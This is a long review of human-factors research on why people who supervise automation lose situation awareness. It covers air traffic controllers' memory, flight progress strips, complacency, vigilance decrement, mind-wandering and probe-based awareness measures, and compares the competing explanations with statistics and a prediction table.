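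Controllers' recall of altitude doesn't fit so neatly in conflicts where one aircraft was climbing through the altitude of another that was flying level. They recalled the level aircraft's altitude 72 per cent of the time but the climbing aircraft's assigned altitude only 18 per cent of the time. The score for the climbing aircraft rose only to 30 per cent when Gronlund and colleagues also accepted answers within 2,000 feet of its current altitude.

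The controllers also seemed unaware of how poor their memory was. When asked for a range that they were 95 per cent sure contained the right altitude, they gave ranges averaging about 1,300 feet for the climbing aircraft and 3,300 feet for the level one. If the controllers had authorised these climbs, they were worst at remembering an altitude they had recently assigned. This would also be worrying for a controller taking over Flight 218, which is descending through another aircraft's altitude.

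### The dispute over flight progress strips

In the early 1990s, the FAA planned to replace paper flight progress strips with an electronic display. Each strip had space for 31 pieces of information about a flight, including its route and altitude. Controllers wrote changes on it and moved it around a rack beside the radar. Hopkin and others feared that controllers would remember less if a computer did this work.

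Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994), in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, cited the generation effect as a reason to take this fear seriously. "O. U. Vortac" is a pen name shared by three psychologists, including Gronlund, so Vortac's work on strips and Gronlund's work on handling are not entirely independent.

Twenty academy instructors took part, ten in each group. The normal group could write on the strips and rearrange them. The restricted group could not write on the strips or touch them. Their strips showed only four pieces of information, and the experimenters had glued the strip holders together. In the second of two scenarios, controllers in the normal group made an average of 127 marks and changes each, although one controller made just a single mark or change.

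Sixteen minutes into that scenario, the experimenters paused the traffic and asked the controllers to mark every aircraft on a map. The normal group recalled 30 per cent of the aircraft with the right call sign, and the restricted group recalled 44 per cent. Regardless of call sign, the normal group recalled 63 per cent and the restricted group 75 per cent. The groups did not differ reliably in the number of aircraft recalled with the right call sign or in the accuracy of their positions. When the experimenters gave the controllers each call sign and asked for other details, such as the aircraft's route and type, the two groups did about equally well.

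The groups did differ in prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intended action later. Three pilots made requests before reaching the controller's sector: one for a route around bad weather, one for a lower altitude, and one for a direct route to Kansas City. The controllers had to tell the pilots to stand by, then remember to answer them once they arrived. The restricted group remembered to grant more of these requests.

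The restricted group also seemed better at planning. When the controllers drew the paths that five aircraft would follow over the next ten minutes, the restricted group anticipated 80 per cent of the turns they later ordered, and the normal group 52 per cent. But the normal group may have been quicker to notice when an aircraft needed to turn, since the restricted group had about one more route change left to make at the end of the first scenario. Controllers who put off unexpected turns will look better at predicting the turns they make.

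### What ten people per group can show

An experiment of this size would probably miss a benefit as large as the average generation effect, about 0.40 standard deviations. The typical chance variation in the difference between two groups of *n* people (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With ten people in each group, this is 0.45, which is larger than the effect.

With ten people per group, the groups would have to differ by at least 0.94 standard deviations, or 2.1 standard errors, to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If marking strips improved memory by 0.40 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the benefit only about 14 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require roughly 100 people in each group, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 standard deviations. Vortac and colleagues could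 not have recruited that many instructors, because their 20 participants were nearly everyone suitable at the academy.

The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that marking strips has no effect on memory. But low statistical power doesn't explain why the restricted group recalled more aircraft than the normal group. Low power makes a real benefit hard to distinguish from chance, but it doesn't make the group with the benefit likely to score lower. Vortac and colleagues similarly note that their non-significant results did not tend to favour the normal group.

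Even if marking strips helped by 0.40 standard deviations, the normal group would score lower than the restricted group by chance about 19 per cent of the time, so the map test is only mild evidence against a benefit. The other tests add less evidence than they seem to, because they involved the same twenty people. A few controllers with unusually good memories in the restricted group could have raised its scores on several tests at once.

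Low power can't explain the significant advantage in prospective memory either. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the real advantage may be smaller than Vortac and colleagues found.

### Clerical work and decisions

Controllers in both groups made all the decisions. For example, a controller with glued strips who wanted TCA-483 to climb to 32,000 feet still had to choose the altitude, check that no other aircraft was in the way and tell the pilot. The only step left out was crossing out "300" on the strip and writing "320".

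A controller who writes "320" has already generated the altitude and said it aloud. Writing it down is more like copying a complete word than working one out, and copying helped Storm and colleagues' students less. If the generation effect depends on making the decision, we should expect little or no difference between Vortac and colleagues' two groups. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that controllers would remember just as much if software made the decisions.

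Willems and Truitt's results therefore don't conflict with these findings. Their controllers stopped making decisions and talking to pilots when they watched traffic, and they remembered less. Vortac and colleagues' restricted group kept doing both and remembered at least as much as the normal group. Gronlund and colleagues' first experiment also suggests that controllers don't need to do the writing themselves, since they recalled most of the altitudes even though a colleague marked the strips for them.

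The memory tests weren't well suited to measuring a generation effect. Vortac and colleagues asked what altitude an aircraft had when it entered the sector, an altitude the controller hadn't chosen. Remembering a later change to 32,000 feet wouldn't have helped the controller answer.

Not all work with strips is clerical, however. A controller who pushes a strip out of line as a reminder has decided that something about the flight needs attention. Hopkin's argument was about reminders like this. The prospective memory result is some evidence against it, because the controllers who couldn't move their strips remembered more of the delayed requests. But Hopkin mainly claimed that people who create a reminder know what it is for, which Vortac and colleagues did not test.

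Earlier research gave some support to the idea that writing helps. Zingale, Gromelski and Stein (1992), in *Preliminary studies of planning and flight strip use*, trained aviation students to direct simulated traffic and found that those who wrote more on their strips tended to perform better and remember more of their own instructions. This is close to what the generation effect would predict, but the students decided how much to write, so the more capable or conscientious ones may have written more and also remembered more.

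In *Influence of individual experience and flight strips on air traffic controller memory*, Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues (1993) allowed notes in one condition and forbade them in another. But only the strips in the first condition had arrows showing each aircraft's direction, so any difference between the conditions could come from the arrows, the writing or both.

### More time to watch the radar

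Vortac and colleagues suggested that controllers without strip work had more attention to spare for the traffic and could take a more strategic view of it. The time taken to answer the telephone, a simple measure of spare attention, did not support this idea. The restricted group averaged 28 seconds and the normal group 23 seconds, but the difference was not reliable.

*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) provides better evidence. Twenty controllers at the Atlanta centre directed simulated traffic in a familiar sector for 25 minutes with strips and 25 minutes without them. In the session without strips, they had a notepad but wrote very little on it. They looked at the radar for about 19 minutes in that session, compared with 14 minutes in the session with strips, although several thought they had looked at it less without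 strips.

This could explain why Vortac and colleagues' restricted group recalled more aircraft. Marking a strip might help a controller remember that flight while taking time away from watching the others. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, an experiment that removed all strip work would find little change in memory, even if writing helped somewhat. Albright and colleagues didn't test what the controllers remembered, so this remains a guess.

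When Albright and colleagues removed the strips altogether, controllers called up a flight plan on the computer 22 times on average, compared with 6 times when they had strips. They also took about 35 seconds to grant a pilot's request, compared with 24. Their workload and an expert's ratings of their performance did not reliably change. The controllers could deal with requests immediately, so the delay probably came from looking up information. The result therefore doesn't contradict Vortac and colleagues' finding about delayed requests.

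### Writing things down so as not to remember them

Half an hour in a simulator may not include the situations in which strips matter most. For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay spent four months with a team of controllers near Paris and visited eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Mackay argues that designers can't easily replace the physical use of strips, partly for reasons that have little to do with what one person remembers. For example, controllers can follow each other's work without interrupting, and the strips still work when the computers fail.

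In *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* (2001), Durso, Batsakes and colleagues had experienced controllers observe about 220 hours of live traffic control at five US centres. The controllers they watched most often marked routine steps, such as making radio contact with an aircraft or passing it to the next controller, about 2.8 times every ten minutes. They marked instructions they had given only about 0.8 times every ten minutes, so most of the writing did not record a decision about where an aircraft should go.

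The controllers also moved strips, pushed them out of line or pointed to them about 2.6 times every ten minutes. Ten other controllers rated the importance of each kind of mark or activity and didn't consider these actions important, although some were the kind of reminder that Hopkin had in mind. The marks they did consider important mostly recorded instructions that the controller had given.

Durso and colleagues then interviewed controllers about particular marks. In the first round, 84 per cent of the 186 controllers said the mark had some benefit beyond satisfying the rules. Across both rounds, controllers said the main benefits of the most frequent and important marks were communication with colleagues and help with memory. These are opinions, and controllers may not know how much a mark helps them.

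However, when the controllers said that marks helped their memory, they mostly meant that a mark saved them from having to remember something. This is almost the opposite of the generation effect. A controller who writes "320" on a strip can stop trying to remember it, because the number will still be there after a telephone call.

A freeze probe hides the strips along with the radar, so it would penalise controllers who rely on their notes. This could be another reason why Vortac and colleagues' normal group recalled fewer aircraft, since they had been using the strips as a memory aid and lost them for the test. A real-time probe that left the strips in view would show whether these controllers knew less about the traffic or had just kept more of the information on paper.

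## Could passive operators have stopped paying attention instead?

The controllers in the experiments on flight progress strips were all directing traffic, so they had to pay attention to it. People who watch software direct traffic have less need to. They may check the software too rarely, tire of watching, or look at the display while thinking about something else. They would then know less about the traffic because they took in less, whether or not they also forgot more.

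### Gauges that mostly look after themselves

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, asked 24 adults to do three flight tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges. When a pointer drifted from the centre, the software usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

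Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the software corrected 14 faults in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both groups had noticed most faults in training, when they did all three tasks by hand. After four blocks with the software, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults that the software missed, while the constant-reliability group still caught few of them.

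The gap between the groups was statistically reliable from the second block onwards, so it took less than 20 minutes to appear. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a similar delay in what seems to be a fuller account of the same experiment. In its second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected the software's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

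These results are hard to explain by memory. The pointer was in full view when participants had to respond, so they didn't need to recall anything. Both groups had also handed the same job to the software, but only one did badly, so handing over a task is not enough to make people miss its failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues had told the participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, although they also asked them to supervise the software. The participants may therefore have neglected the software partly because they were following instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

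If passive operators had stopped paying attention to the gauges, they should have had more attention for the other tasks. But the two groups did about equally well at tracking the target and managing the fuel. A glance at a gauge may take too little attention to affect those scores, or the scores may have been too crude to show the effect. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, fuel scores varied so widely between people that the researchers could not confirm an apparent benefit of automation.

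Willems and Truitt's controllers remembered less when they were monitoring and had no aircraft to direct, so competition between tasks can't explain much of the drop either.

### Is it complacent to look less?

The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, describes complacency as resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But an operator who assumes that a very reliable system is working will nearly always be right, and checking it takes time away from other things.

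The gauges experiment can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges every 20 seconds and notices any fault that is showing. Faults last ten seconds, so the participant will catch half of those the software misses. With 30 glances in a ten-minute block, that means three or four faults if the software misses seven, but only one if it misses two. By glancing twice as often, the participant would catch every fault, but with the more reliable software the extra 30 glances would add only one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much the extra glances disrupt the other tasks.

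Neville Moray argued that missed failures are not enough to prove complacency. Even someone who checks a system as often as an ideal observer would, given its reliability and the time and effort checking takes, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, researchers have to work out that ideal rate and find that the operator checks less often. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people caught and how quickly they responded. These measures do not show whether the constant-reliability group checked too rarely or the variable-reliability group checked more than it needed to.

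The results don't fit a simple version of rational checking, however. Participants whose software always missed seven faults had more to gain from looking than those whose software always missed two, but they did not catch a reliably larger share. These subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Over the whole experiment, the variable-reliability group faced about the same number of failures as the constant-reliability group, so the number of failures can't explain why it caught so many more.

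A more sophisticated observer might still look more often when reliability varies, because if the software can get worse without warning, each look also gives information about how far to trust it. Someone who has seen the same number of failures in every block for an hour learns less from looking again.

Whether the operator's neglect was reasonable makes little difference to awareness. A controller who sensibly stops checking software that fails once a year will know as little about Flights 218 and 640 on the day it fails as a careless controller would.

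### What people looked at before they missed a failure

If people miss failures because they don't look, records of their eye movements should show it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they had no aid. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than those who caught it.

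This finding directly supports an explanation based on attention, although some of the difference could arise because controllers who suspect a conflict look at the radar more. It contrasts with the unchanged fixations in Willems and Truitt's experiment, perhaps because their watchers had no aid to rely on for spotting conflicts.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded checking differently. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, but the readings needed to check its diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each click showed one reading for ten seconds. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, so the experimenters could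 tell who had seen enough to catch a mistake.

Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments of this type, in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail in training were especially likely to skip checks. But a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis even though everything they needed to reject it had been on the screen.

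Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests two reasons this can happen. Some people notice that the readings contradict the aid but decide to trust the aid anyway. Others open the readings without noticing the contradiction, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking but not seeing.

This second failure is one of attention, because the person has the reading in view but doesn't think about it enough. Depth of processing would also predict it, since a person can open a pressure graph because the procedure requires it, without considering what it means for the diagnosis. The two explanations describe much the same event here, and eye tracking would not distinguish them.

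Operators can also get information without looking at a display. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder had pilots fly into icing conditions with an aid that identified where the ice was. Pilots often followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel the error from the aircraft's movements. The problem was worse when the aid also recommended what to do. These pilots had no display to neglect, but they may have doubted what they felt.

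#### Checking and taking over

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment gives a reason to doubt that poor checking explains the whole out-of-the-loop problem. They assigned 56 engineering students to work with no aid, an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the right actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student approved them.

Students showed signs of complacency with all three aids, regardless of how much each one did. But they had trouble returning to manual work only after using the aid that carried out the actions. If they struggled because they had stopped checking, students with the other two aids should have struggled too. Lack of practice at carrying out the actions seems a better explanation, as it did when Endsley and Kaber's participants recovered poorly from failures.

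An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues suggested the opposite. Their most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. People who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down. Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure differed between the conditions and that practice had strong effects, so we can't be sure that the extra checking helped. But the experiment does show that handing over more of a task doesn't necessarily make people check less, at least when they have limited time to object.

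### Tiring of the watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols sometimes missed faint signals from submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people watching for computer intrusions, operating partly automated trains and supervising industrial processes.

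Detections can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling signals from everything else (lower sensitivity) or because the watcher now wants stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter response criterion). To separate these explanations, researchers need both the proportion of signals the watcher reports (*H*) and the proportion of non-signals the watcher wrongly reports (the false alarm rate, *F*). They calculate sensitivity as *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion as *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

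Suppose a controller is monitoring software that keeps aircraft apart and has to call out any pair on course to come too close together. At the start of the watch, the controller calls out 84 per cent of these pairs and wrongly calls out 16 per cent of safe pairs. An hour later, the controller calls out only 69 per cent of the dangerous pairs. What this means depends on the false alarms:

| Time and cause | Dangerous pairs called out | Safe pairs called out | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
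|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| An hour later, if only the criterion has changed | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| An hour later, if only sensitivity has changed | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

If false alarms have fallen to 7 per cent, the controller can still tell dangerous pairs from safe ones as well as before, and is only less willing to raise the alarm. That might be sensible if conflicts are rarer than the controller expected. If false alarms have risen to 31 per cent, the controller has become much worse at telling the pairs apart, and only this would count as a loss of awareness.

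Parasuraman and colleagues reported detection rates and response times for the gauges but not false alarm rates, so their constant-reliability group could have been less sensitive, more reluctant to press the key, or both.

#### Exhausted or bored?

Vigilance researchers disagree about why sensitivity falls. In 2008, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended the resource theory, according to which watching for rare signals is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. The rival view is that the work is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015, in which people have as much capacity at the end of a watch as at the start but gradually lose control over how they use it, and more of it goes to their own thoughts.

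Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, so an operator who has been idling has less attention available when something goes wrong. This could explain why Willems and Truitt's controllers answered slowly when they monitored heavy traffic, even though they rated their workload as low. But in Kaber's experiment with different levels of automation, large changes in workload had little effect on awareness, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

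In 2011, Ariga and Lleras found that brief mental breaks improved performance on a vigilance task, but this does little to settle the dispute. A break might let people recover used-up resources, as the resource theory predicts, or it might equally renew their interest in a task that had become automatic.

Whichever theory is right, the vigilance decrement poorly explains several of the losses in passive operators. It builds up over a watch, so it should hardly have begun in studies as short as these. Rantanen tested his students' memory about 20 minutes into a scenario, and Kaber and Endsley's trials, in which sharing decisions affected awareness, lasted ten minutes.

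The gauge experiments also don't fit this explanation. The variable-reliability group's detection rate was higher after 40 minutes than near the start, and people who had only the gauges to watch, which must have been more monotonous, missed few failures. But those failures were fairly frequent, with two to seven every ten minutes in the first experiment, and someone waiting for a monthly fault has much more reason to lose interest.

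### What pilots think about

Mind-wandering could begin much sooner than fatigue. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator into New York. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The pilots could let the flight computer calculate when to descend, or calculate it themselves and enter each altitude and speed. The autopilot steered between the points either way.

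Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task in front of them, 2 for something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or 3 for anything unrelated, such as dinner. The experimenter asked each pilot eight times and collected 144 answers in total.

| Situation when the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated to the flight |
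|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot managing the descent | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer managing the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Aircraft missing its target altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Aircraft meeting its targets | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Pilot adjusting the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Pilot not adjusting the automation | 24% | 52% | 25% |

When the computer managed the descent, the pilots thought more often about the wider flight but no more often about unrelated matters. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation itself makes people stop paying attention. It also fits poorly with the working memory explanation, in which people who leave the decisions to a machine lack a plan, because these pilots seem to have spent most of the time they saved on planning.

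The pilots' minds wandered when things were going well and they had nothing to adjust. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots may choose good moments to think about something else, and that people in any supervisory role might do the same. They also note that planning can mean worrying about whether the automation will do what it should, which may not tell a pilot much more about anything else.

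Casner and Schooler didn't test the pilots' awareness, so we don't know whether those who daydreamed knew less. The pilots chose how much automation to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from moments when they were managing the descent themselves. Both options were highly automated, so the experiment can't show what pilots think about when they fly by hand. The pilots also knew that the researchers were evaluating them during a short and demanding part of a flight, so their minds probably wandered less than they would on a long ocean crossing.

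According to UCSB, Schooler's university, the two researchers later had pilots monitor a flight. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time, and these often led them to miss events. They missed a quarter of what they were supposed to catch. Pilots also missed events while talking to controllers or setting up the aircraft's systems, so keeping operators busy will not necessarily keep them aware.

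### Does trust make the mind wander?

A natural explanation is that people stop thinking about a machine once they trust it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with sixteen staff of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who supervised the autopilot of a simulated drone. The autopilot steered round each obstacle, but sometimes it turned towards another one, and the participant had to click a button to make the drone descend. It made this mistake at 7 per cent of the obstacles on one day and at 40 per cent on another.

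About every two minutes, the participants reported what they had been thinking about and how much they trusted the autopilot. They trusted the safer autopilot more (an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9), but they had thoughts unrelated to the task about as often with either one. The share of reports describing unrelated thoughts rose from 30 to 47 per cent over each session of about 50 minutes, though the rise was statistically reliable only by the last ten minutes.

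Mind-wandering and complacency therefore seem to be different problems, since reliability affected complacency in Parasuraman's laboratory but had no detectable effect on mind-wandering here. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to affect people's thoughts, and that experts who have used a system for years might behave differently.

The results also appear to conflict with Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots' minds wandered less when the flight was going badly, possibly because Gouraud and colleagues compared whole sessions, whereas Casner and Schooler compared individual moments. A pilot about to miss an altitude has to act immediately, but a participant with an unreliable autopilot still had long stretches with no obstacle in sight.

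#### Eyes on the screen, mind elsewhere

Gouraud and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes. In the ten seconds before people reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils were slightly smaller than when they had been focused on the task, and they blinked more often. How long they fixated and how often their eyes jumped did not reliably differ. Willems and Truitt's controllers could therefore have been daydreaming even though their fixations did not change.

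Even so, the participants caught 92 per cent of the safer autopilot's mistakes and 87 per cent of the less reliable one's. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, which would have made danger easy to notice. Such warnings can bring back the attention of someone whose mind has wandered, but they don't provide the background knowledge a controller would need to take over thirteen aircraft. Gouraud and colleagues did not measure that knowledge.

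Participants had the same passive role with both autopilots, so the experiment can't show that automation makes the mind wander. Mind wandering rose slowly over a session, which suggests that monotony causes it, and monotony would also affect a person doing dull work by hand. Monotony also doesn't explain why participants in other experiments lost awareness early, unless the 30 per cent rate of unrelated thoughts in the first ten minutes was already higher than it would have been under manual control.

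#### Attention that depends on control

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people may lose interest in a task when they no longer feel that their own actions produce the results. On this view, passive operators would pay less attention because they had not made the decisions, and they would know less for both reasons.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, provides some evidence that attention can improve without more decisions. In the study, 40 students did flight tasks while a computer switched one task between manual and automatic control. For half the students, the switches depended on the electrical activity of their own brains, which served as a measure of engagement. Each of the others received the switching schedule of one of these students, so both groups spent the same amount of time on manual control.

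Among students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency, those whose own brain activity controlled when they switched to and from manual work had better situation awareness. The timing of the manual work might explain this, perhaps because it kept them engaged, but the amount can't. The result applies to only some of the students, and the switching did not reliably improve anyone's performance.

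Casner found something similar in a 2006 study of pilots who had lost track of where they were while using navigation aids. Even a perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going was enough to restore their awareness. This result could support either explanation. The conversation made the pilots pay attention to their surroundings and the map, but a pilot who says "we're ten miles south of the river" has also generated that information by working out the position and putting it into words.

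### Learning not to respond

An operator might also see a failure, understand it and do nothing. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) explain this complacency by proposing that people who work with automation learn that the right response to a fault is usually no response. Their paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, models this learning with a simulated network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience.

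This could have happened with the gauges. In a block with reliable software, 14 faults required no action from the participant and two required a key press. The gauge keys didn't work while the software was correcting a fault. Each correction slightly strengthened the association between a drifting pointer and doing nothing. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to overcome this habit. Under manual control, every drifting pointer had strengthened the habit of pressing a key.

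A habit of doing nothing differs from simple inattention and from forgetting, because the participant may look at the pointer and still know which key to press. The habit also doesn't require misplaced trust, since doing nothing was correct in most cases.

The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of periodically handing control back to the operator. Accounting for all four with a single mechanism is impressive. But researchers already knew of these effects, and reproducing known effects is an easier test than predicting new ones.

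The number of times participants had to respond also can't explain the effect of variable reliability. Participants whose software missed seven faults in every block had more practice at responding than those whose software alternated between missing seven and missing two, yet they did worse. The change from block to block must therefore matter too, perhaps because it prevents either habit from becoming settled.

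Learning fits one of Parasuraman and colleagues' findings particularly well. In the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the software stopped correcting faults, and participants had to deal with all 16 in each block. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the variable-reliability group. If these participants had simply chosen to attend to other things, we might expect them to return to the gauges quickly once the software was clearly useless, since Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affects people more than seeing it work. A habit built over nearly two hours would take longer to reverse. But participants who weren't looking at the gauges might have been slow to realise that the software had stopped working, so inattention could produce the same slow recovery.

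This account's main weakness as an explanation of lost awareness is that it concerns what people do rather than what they know. A controller who had learned not to respond to converging aircraft could still mark both on a map and name them as a conflict. The account therefore can't explain why Willems and Truitt's controllers placed fewer labels after watching, or why Endsley and Kiris's participants understood less about their routes. It could, however, explain why someone with good awareness of Flights 218 and 640 might wait for the software to turn one of them.

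## What does each explanation predict, for operators and for reviewers of AI work?

Forgetting, shallow thinking, lacking a plan, inattention and fatigue could each leave a controller unaware that Flight 218 is descending towards Flight 640. But they should do so under different conditions, so experimenters can try to tell them apart. The table compares what each explanation predicts when one person makes the decisions and another only watches. Attentional disengagement means looking at or thinking about a task less because the machine seems to be handling it.

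| Question | Generation effect | Depth of processing | Working memory | Attentional disengagement | Vigilance decrement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss appear at once or grow with time? | At once | At once | At once, and more when there is more to track | Usually after the person has seen the machine work well | It grows over the watch |
| Does gaze change? | No | The amount of looking may not, but people compare related items less | People look back at the same items more often | People look less, unless only their minds wander | Gradually, for example towards longer fixations |
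| Does the loss vanish when the displays stay in view? | Yes for displayed facts, no for plans and reasons | No, because people still have to work out what the facts mean | Largely, if the displays also show the plan | Not for faults that people have to notice unprompted | No |
| Does it affect only items the person did not decide? | Yes | No, it affects items the person did not think about | No, it affects items whose plan the person does not know | It affects whatever the machine handles | No, it affects everything the person is watching |
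| Does a demanding question about meaning remove it? | Not entirely | Yes | Only if answering reveals the plan | Yes, for the item in question | Briefly at most |
| Does higher machine reliability worsen it? | No | Only if people think less about each item as a result | No | Yes | Yes, if faults become rarer |

The memory and attention explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about timing and reliability. If passive operators know less because they didn't make the decisions, the loss should appear within minutes, however reliable the software is. If they know less because they stopped paying attention, the loss would probably appear later, after a run of successes or something else gave them a reason to stop. But operators who already trust the software might stop paying attention immediately, so an experimenter would have to vary the software's reliability as well as time the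 loss.

The explanations can also work together. If trust in the software makes a controller think less about each instruction, the software's reliability should affect what the controller remembers but not where the controller looks. That result would be good evidence that trust matters, but not that the controller had looked away.

Gaze is also a weak test of the working memory explanation. Watchers who can't predict an aircraft's altitude should have to check it repeatedly. Willems and Truitt found no reliable change in the number of fixations, but the total could stay the same if controllers returned to some aircraft more often and neglected others.

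### Do operators need to remember what they can look up?

A freeze probe hides the displays, so it may reveal memory losses that do no harm at work. Gronlund and colleagues considered this possibility after finding that controllers remembered an aircraft's altitude no better when they had handled the aircraft more. They note that the displays are always at least as reliable as memory, so a controller who can find a figure quickly may do better to look it up. Hopkin argued in 1980 that forgetting old altitudes may be as vital a skill for controllers as remembering.

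In 1996, Durso suggested to Gronlund and colleagues that the time a controller takes to find information might be a good measure of awareness. Finding it quickly depends on knowing where each aircraft is, and controllers remember positions very well. In a later experiment on aircraft importance, Gronlund and colleagues found that controllers placed aircraft that would never conflict with anything almost as accurately as level aircraft on a collision course. The difference was 0.4 centimetres on the radar, or just over a nautical mile, and was not statistically reliable.

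Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, distinguish two kinds of awareness. Operators hold some information in memory and leave other information in the world, remembering where it is so they can get to it quickly. On this view, a controller would remember the general state of the traffic and anything urgent, such as two aircraft now in conflict, and leave details such as call signs on the display.

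This theory predicts that controllers will answer real-time probes fastest from memory, a little more slowly when they have to look in a place they know, and slowest when they have to search the whole display. Only searching the whole display would indicate poor awareness. Researchers can test part of this prediction by recording whether controllers glance at the radar before they answer.

Controllers may also remember how two figures compare without remembering either one. If one aircraft is at 23,000 feet and another at 27,000, it may be enough to know which is higher. In Gronlund and colleagues' second experiment, controllers gave the exact speed of 19 to 29 per cent of aircraft, depending on the aircraft's role in the traffic, but their answers were usually within 20 knots. When controllers could not recall the exact speed of either aircraft in a pair, some still always knew which was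 faster and others never did.

A freeze probe that accepts only exact speeds would miss this difference between controllers, but an experimenter could just as easily use the probe to ask which aircraft is faster.

#### Endsley's reply

Endsley argued in 1995 that "highly relevant, attended to, and processed information, should be most receptive to recall". If a controller who has just been directing traffic can't name the aircraft that are about to conflict, he or she probably hadn't understood the danger. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model, concluded that they rested on misunderstandings, and denied that the model places awareness strictly inside the head. Critics have replied that the model's diagram still reduces the environment to a single arrow leading into the operator's awareness. Wickens (2015), in *Situation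 Awareness*, agreed with Endsley about the misunderstandings and strongly endorsed using the concept in practice.

Some evidence supports Endsley's side. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for tests that question operators directly, especially SAGAT, and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice despite concerns about its usability. In 1971, Bisseret found that highly skilled controllers recalled aircraft data better than average ones did, which would be surprising if memory were irrelevant to the job. However, better recall could be a result of skill without contributing to it.

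It is also unclear how much performance depends on what people remember and how much on what they can find quickly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, but this overall association does not separate the two kinds of awareness.

Endsley's position is strongest when the display doesn't show what the controller needs. If the software has planned a turn for Flight 640 but the turn isn't on the screen, a controller who knows exactly where to look still won't find it. Looking things up also takes time. A controller who needs six facts and takes four seconds to find each one will spend 24 seconds searching. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each would close by more than six nautical miles, which is more than the minimum distance allowed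 between them.

#### Covering and uncovering the display

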